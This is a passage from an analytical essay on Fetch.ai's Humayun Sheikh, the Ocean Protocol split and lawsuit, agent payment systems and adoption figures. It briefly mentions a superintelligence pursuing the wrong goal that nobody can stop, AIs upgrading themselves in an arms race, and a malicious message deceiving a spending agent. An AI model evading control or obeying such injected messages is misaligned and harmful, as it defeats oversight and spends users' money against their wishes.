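The company knew it needed rules as well as records. According to Jones and Silverman, it asked researchers at the Imperial College event for help building regulatory requirements for agents and vendors into its platform, so that automated payments and healthcare transactions would be lawful and safe. This is a sensible response to the problem of enforcement, but it also lets whoever writes the requirements keep people out, so it makes the platform safer partly by making it less decentralized.

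Sheikh also doesn't say which regulator his promise is meant for. He told Thinking Crypto that Fetch.ai had moved its crypto operations to Dubai, which was "much more welcoming", and that British banks were reluctant to serve crypto companies. Those are ordinary business reasons, but a network with users in fifty countries and its crypto operations in one of them may not be accountable to any particular regulator.

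These arguments don't address the possibility that a superintelligence might be dangerous however many people own it. Sheikh knows the idea, since he told Thinking Crypto that his favourite book was *Superintelligence* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which is largely about a machine that pursues the wrong goal and that nobody can stop. But when the host asked what kept him up at night, he talked about jobs. He said that one programmer with AI tools could do the work of ten, and that television dramas might no longer need actors. He expected people to adapt, and thought that science, especially biotechnology, would absorb some of the freed-up effort. He came closest to Bostrom's problem with his example of a self-teaching AGI that has "the wrong model in itself", and the remedy he offered was to make it visible.

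Goertzel has gone further into this. He told Shapira he had convinced himself mathematically that a superintelligence could keep good goals while rewriting its own code, but he had not found a way to prove the same for a system of roughly human level, which would come first. His answers don't much help the alliance's case, because that proof is missing whether the system runs in one company's data centre or on a million phones.

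He also said that "there can be bad decentralized things", and that a global network without an owner was either essential or "really scary", depending on how far one trusts the leaders of the great powers. He feared an arms race in which rival governments' AIs upgrade themselves ever faster. This is the best safety argument for an AGI that no government owns, but it fits badly with an alliance that advertised itself as speeding up the race. Asked whether he would double the pace of everyone's research, Goertzel said yes, because he expected his own group to get there first, a reason every competitor could also give.

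### Ocean Protocol leaves

Sheikh told Thinking Crypto that decentralization had an "inherent problem" because it was much harder to make decisions and put things together. The alliance was his solution, with "one governance" over four or five technologies. But its founding terms were much looser. The partners shared a currency but had no joint control over the people who could sell it. Fetch.ai had announced that each foundation would keep its own leadership, legal identity and stock of tokens, and would be "free to do as they like".

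The alliance grew at first, adding the computing network CUDOS in September 2024. On 9 October 2025, the Ocean Protocol Foundation withdrew its directors and resigned with immediate effect, according to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*. The foundation wanted its own funding and planned to use part of the profits from spin-out companies to buy back and destroy OCEAN. Holders had by then converted about 81% of the OCEAN supply into FET. The alliance responded mildly at first, saying that "transitions are natural."

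The mildness ended when the board of Superintelligence Alliance, the company behind the alliance, said Ocean appeared to be in breach of contract. The board took legal advice and suspended the bridge, the service that converted OCEAN into FET. In March 2024, Fetch.ai had told holders they could swap "10 years from now if they want to". About 270 million OCEAN remained unconverted, at 37,334 addresses, and most of those holders presumably had no part in the quarrel. A small board could stop all of them from converting, which is the sort of power Sheikh objects to in a large corporation.

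Sheikh responded publicly on 21 October in a post collected by Bubblemaps, which traces token movements between wallets. He wrote that Ocean had "mislead their own community" and converted reward tokens "for their own pockets". Ocean replied six days later that the tokens belonged to Ocean Expeditions, formerly oceanDAO, which had never signed the merger agreement. A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, is run by token votes and blockchain programs.

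Fetch Compute, a Fetch.ai company, and three token holders sued on 4 November in a federal court in New York. According to CryptoSlate's *Crypto’s flagship AI project fractures*, they allege that Ocean led people to believe the DAO would automatically distribute some 700 million OCEAN as rewards. They say Ocean's founders moved the DAO's assets to a Cayman Islands company in June 2025 and began converting OCEAN into FET in July. The founders allegedly converted 661 million OCEAN into 286 million FET, nearly half of everything the merger had set aside for Ocean's holders, and then sold about 263 million FET. The plaintiffs say these sales, which amounted to more than a tenth of the FET in circulation, pushed the price down. Ocean's lawyer called the case "a very strange lawsuit" designed for social media, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

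If the plaintiffs are right, their case is a strong objection to Sheikh's argument for the ledger. The conversions were visible to anyone on a public blockchain for about three months before Ocean left. The record didn't stop them, and it could not settle who owned the tokens or what Ocean had promised. The sales took place on centralized exchanges, where the ledger shows tokens arriving but not each trade. The ledger did help people reconstruct events afterwards, but Fetch.ai's side still needed a judge to resolve the dispute.

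The alliance has survived in a smaller form. In 2026 Goertzel was still planning its own blockchain, for around the end of the year. He was also setting up a separate project, OpenBGI, because he needed far more computing power and people. He joked that "building a token called ASI is easier than building the actual ASI". Shapira put the token's market value at $541 million, about 7% of the $7.5 billion at the launch, although the launch figure counted every planned token and a market value normally counts only those in circulation.

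The lawsuit had stalled over who could be sued. In February 2026, according to Law360's *Fetch Compute, Inc. et al v. Pon et al*, Ocean's founders argued that a Manhattan court had no jurisdiction over defendants in Romania and Germany, or over the decentralized organization.

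## What has he said since 2025, and how does it compare with events?

Before the quarrel with Ocean broke out, Sheikh spent much of 2025 discussing why so few people used agents. On 13 February he discussed the question on the AI-Curious podcast episode *AI Agents Are Here; Why Aren’t They Mainstream?* (2025). Only the show notes survive, not a transcript. They describe the technology as ready and attribute the delay to missing common protocols, weak infrastructure and poor interoperability (agents from different makers can't easily work together).

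The notes open with someone asking an agent to book a holiday in Tokyo, including flights, hotels and dinners. If the airline's agent gives the landing time in Tokyo time and the restaurant's agent reads it as London time, the traveller could end up with a table for the wrong evening. A protocol prevents this by fixing what each message must contain. Fetch.ai's proposed "Google for AI Agents" would help agents find one another, but it wouldn't ensure that they interpret each other's messages correctly.

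Sheikh was right that standards mattered, but one of the most important came from Anthropic, a much larger company than his. In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect language models to outside tools. According to *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026), Fetch.ai's platform Agentverse now supports the protocol, so people can reach Agentverse from Anthropic's Claude Desktop.

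The AI-Curious notes also say that language models are becoming a commodity, and that Sheikh hinted at a new one designed for agents. A small company has little to gain from making a commodity, so the new model would need to do something for agents that general models could not. The notes don't explain what that would be.

There is even less record of what he said in two more appearances from that spring. Talking Tokens, a crypto podcast, lists the episode's topics as the surge of interest in agents and how anyone can build an app with AI in ten minutes. Its newsletter is undated but links to news of fraud accusations against Argentina's president, Javier Milei, which broke in mid-February 2025. The Consensus 2025 speaker page has only a biography.

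### Should agents run their own DAOs?

In June 2025, the financial news site Benzinga asked Sheikh whether agents would soon form their own collectives or DAOs. "I don't think that will happen," he said. He argued that the idea had no clear purpose and that speculative fundraising was driving it (*AI Agent Collectives, DAOs Are Overhyped Crypto Narrative, CEO Says*).

This is one of his more persuasive arguments. A DAO lets owners who disagree settle it by a vote, but two agents that share a travel booking can agree on a price and part. It is also unclear how such a vote would work. If each agent had one vote, an owner could win by copying agents, which *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) points out are easy to replicate. If votes were allocated by token holdings, the people who funded the agents would decide, and they could vote without the agents.

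Sheikh objects to AI agents as members of a DAO, so he can consistently support AI as a tool for human members. A language model could, for example, summarise forty pages of proposals before the members vote. In the art project Botto, software makes the pictures and a DAO of human members manages the project.

DAOs run by people have struggled. Fortune (2026) reported that a few large token holders often determine the results, and that investors and founders have soured on DAOs. Jake Brukhman, who runs the crypto investment firm CoinFund, wrote that governance "proved to be almost everywhere else but the [block]chain". Yahya, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, still thought that new founders could reinvent DAOs.

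### Substance and the price of FET

Sheikh widened his criticism on the Quantum Minds podcast, released on 12 August 2025. A press release from the host's company, carried by FXStreet, quotes him as saying that "most crypto projects don't have substance". He also said of agents, "all we are seeing is a lot of gimmicky stuff." Neither quotation names a project, so it is hard to tell whether he included any of his own partners. The test he gave travel companies in 2018, lower costs or less friction, was more useful.

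Later that month he appeared on the CryptoNews Podcast, in the episode *Humayun Sheikh, CEO of Fetch.ai, on AI Agents in Crypto*. One listed topic was "Why is $FET undervalued?", though the host may have chosen that wording. In January 2024 Sheikh had told CoinDesk that he preferred not to comment on token trading. No transcript of the podcast episode turned up, so his answer is unknown. The other listed topics include the acceleration of AI, jobs, and a claim that AI will "unlock" quantum computing and biotechnology, but the list doesn't show how he defended that claim or when he expected it to come true.

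Another heading is "The $FET Crypto Treasury News". A crypto treasury is a company's reserve of tokens, and buying them adds to demand. The news was most likely about Interactive Strength, a listed fitness-equipment company that had announced plans in June to buy FET. Fetch.ai later named it among its "major industry partners". A company that buys FET benefits when the token's price rises, so its partnership is weaker evidence for the technology than a contract with a customer who holds none.

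Whether FET was undervalued depends partly on how much of it agents need to hold, which may be far less than they spend. If agents buy $1 billion of services a year, pay for everything in FET, and each token changes hands ten times a year, they need to hold about $100 million worth at any moment. If they use FET for only 1% of their purchases, they need $1 million worth. People also hold FET to vote, earn network rewards or speculate, so this is not a full valuation.

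The 1% case is a real possibility, and Sheikh could be wrong about FET even if he is right about agents. According to *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*, agents on Agentverse can take FET, ordinary money through the payments company Stripe, or USDC, a token designed to stay worth one dollar. Most people would rather budget in dollars than in something that can lose a tenth of its value overnight.

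### "Useful at scale"

By November 2025 Sheikh's company sounded much more confident. Fetch.ai's post *The Dawn of the Age of Agents* (2025) promoted a documentary by Accumen Media that featured the company and its leaders. The film was hosted on CNBC, which does not make it CNBC's own reporting. According to the post, Sheikh called this the moment "AI becomes useful at scale", three months after he had complained of gimmicks. The post mentions work with Bosch on transport, energy and supply chains, but gives no figures for money saved or tasks completed.

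On 2 December he discussed the Ocean dispute on the CRYPTO 101 episode *Inside the Fetch.ai and Ocean Rift* (2025). According to the episode notes, he presented the lawsuit as a stand for fairness in decentralized governance. The episode has chapters on why the DAO structure failed and how the alliance could compete with Big Tech with fewer resources. He also previewed ASI Chain, the alliance's planned blockchain, which was still on a test network in the second quarter of 2026.

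On 18 December, Fetch.ai announced the *World’s First AI-to-AI Payment for Real-World Transactions* (2025). In its example, two friends' personal agents agreed on a dinner plan, reserved a table through OpenTable and paid while both friends were offline. Sheikh said in the release that agents could now act "without waiting for us to intervene", while users stayed in control.

Users control the agent's spending mainly through a budget. They put money in a separate wallet or let the agent use temporary Visa card details. If the budget is $100, a malicious message that deceives the agent can cost the user at most $100. This is sensible protection, but it does not stop the agent from spending $90 on dinner at the wrong restaurant. Users can also require confirmation before each payment, which would help, but then the agent could not pay while they were offline.

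"World's first" is doubtful, because Visa (2025) announced the same day that agents had completed hundreds of transactions with its partners. Those transactions did not necessarily have an agent on both sides, so Fetch.ai may have been first in a narrower sense. The example also fits poorly with Sheikh's argument that agents make aggregators unnecessary, because OpenTable aggregates restaurants.

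His latest listed talk was in New York on 4 May 2026, at a conference that Fetch.ai sponsored. The company's page, *AI Agent Conference 2026*, lists him in the Grand Ballroom, where the only scheduled session was "Fully Autonomous: The Next Chapter Begins". That was presumably his talk, but no text of it was found.

I found no date for AGI from Sheikh in 2025 or 2026. Demis Hassabis, whose company Sheikh says he backed, told Axios in May that AGI could arrive in four years or sooner (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026). By October, *'It's Soon'* (2026), in The Free Press Journal, reported his estimate as two to three years.

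### Was the technology ready?

The Remote Labor Index is a useful check on the claim that agents were ready in February 2025. It tests agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

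The technology was far from ready for skilled freelance work when Sheikh went on AI-Curious. His August remark about gimmicks was more accurate than the company's November claim about usefulness at scale. But booking a dinner is easier than most freelance projects and depends more on connections to other companies' systems. He may therefore have been right that missing protocols were the problem for dinner bookings, even if they weren't for harder jobs.

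Sheikh told Thinking Crypto in 2024 that useful AI would take many specialist models connected by agents. But a general-purpose model from one large company has the best score on the index. Although it still fails on more than half the projects, which leaves room for specialists, general models have improved much faster than his argument implied.

### Who handles the money?

In research that Visa funded, Visa and the data firm Artemis divide agent payments into two kinds. When an agent books a flight for a person, the payment looks like any other online purchase and a card handles it well. When one program pays another for data or a little computing time, the sum is often well under a dollar, and a fixed card fee could exceed the price. Blockchains with very low fees suit these payments better.

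That supports part of Sheikh's old case for blockchain, but large companies built the systems that Visa and Artemis studied. Coinbase, a crypto exchange, and Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, developed a payment protocol called x402. It went live in May 2025, seven months before Fetch.ai's "first" payment. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, now manages x402. Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo built a rival, the Machine Payments Protocol, with help from Visa.

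| System | Period | Payments | Total value | Mean payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x402 | May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | 109.6 million | about $15.0 million | about 14 cents |
| Machine Payments Protocol | First few weeks from mid-March 2026 | about 115,000 | about $25,000 | about 22 cents |

The means in the last column are calculated from Visa's totals. Visa says the average payment on both systems is a fraction of a cent, but its totals contradict this. It may have meant the typical payment, and a small number of larger payments may have raised the mean.

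Either way, this is a small economy. The $15 million that passed through x402 in nearly a year would pay for 75,000 hotel nights at $200 each. The number of payments is more impressive than their value, which suggests that tiny purchases by programs have become useful before people have let programs do much of their shopping.

Large companies have kept building. In August 2026, Cloudflare launched a browser that only agents can use and wallets that let them shop with their owners' money, according to IBTimes UK's *Cloudflare Builds a Browser Only AI Agents Can Use* (2026). Open projects have a share of the market too. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* describes sites such as ClawGig and ClawTasks, which offer agents paid work and appeared in early 2026 alongside the open-source agent project OpenClaw. Anyone can add an agent cheaply and the sites do little checking, so customers struggle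 to tell which agents are good.

The result falls between the corporate control that Sheikh fears and the open economy he promised. Developers can use x402 without buying FET or joining Fetch.ai's network, and most of its payments run on the blockchains Base, Solana and Polygon. But Coinbase created Base and helped create x402. Nobody has settled who is responsible for agents' mistakes, either. Visa notes that when an agent buys the wrong thing, the user, the platform, the model's maker or the merchant could be to blame.

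### Nearly 3 million agents

Fetch.ai said in November 2025 that users of its chatbot, ASI:One, could reach "nearly 3 million active agents". Its post does not define "active", so an agent might count because it had recently done a task, such as booking a room, or only because its server answered a message.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined another registry, which lists agents on blockchains under an open standard called ERC-8004. The study classed only 0.9% of registrations as genuine. Empty placeholders made up 49.5%, and another 47.0% were mass-produced from templates and rarely touched again. Those percentages may not hold for Agentverse, but Fetch.ai has promised early registrants a lasting advantage, which gives companies a reason to register before they have a working agent.

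The figures for human users are much smaller. AppGoblin's *ASI:One* estimated in May 2026 that the Android app had about 9,600 installations and 792 monthly users. That leaves out iPhones and the web version, which Fetch.ai's home page sends visitors to. Even if those had a hundred times as many users as the Android app, the total would be about 80,000 a month. Palazzolo and Woo's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target* reported that ChatGPT had close to 1 billion weekly users by mid-2026.

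The gap makes Sheikh's plan harder to carry out. A hotel gains little from maintaining an agent on Agentverse if hardly any travellers send their agents there, and travellers have little reason to use it until hotels join. Fetch.ai's home page displays the logos of Hilton and Marriott, which may attract some travellers. OpenAI has an easier task because it already has the travellers and needs to attract only the hotels.
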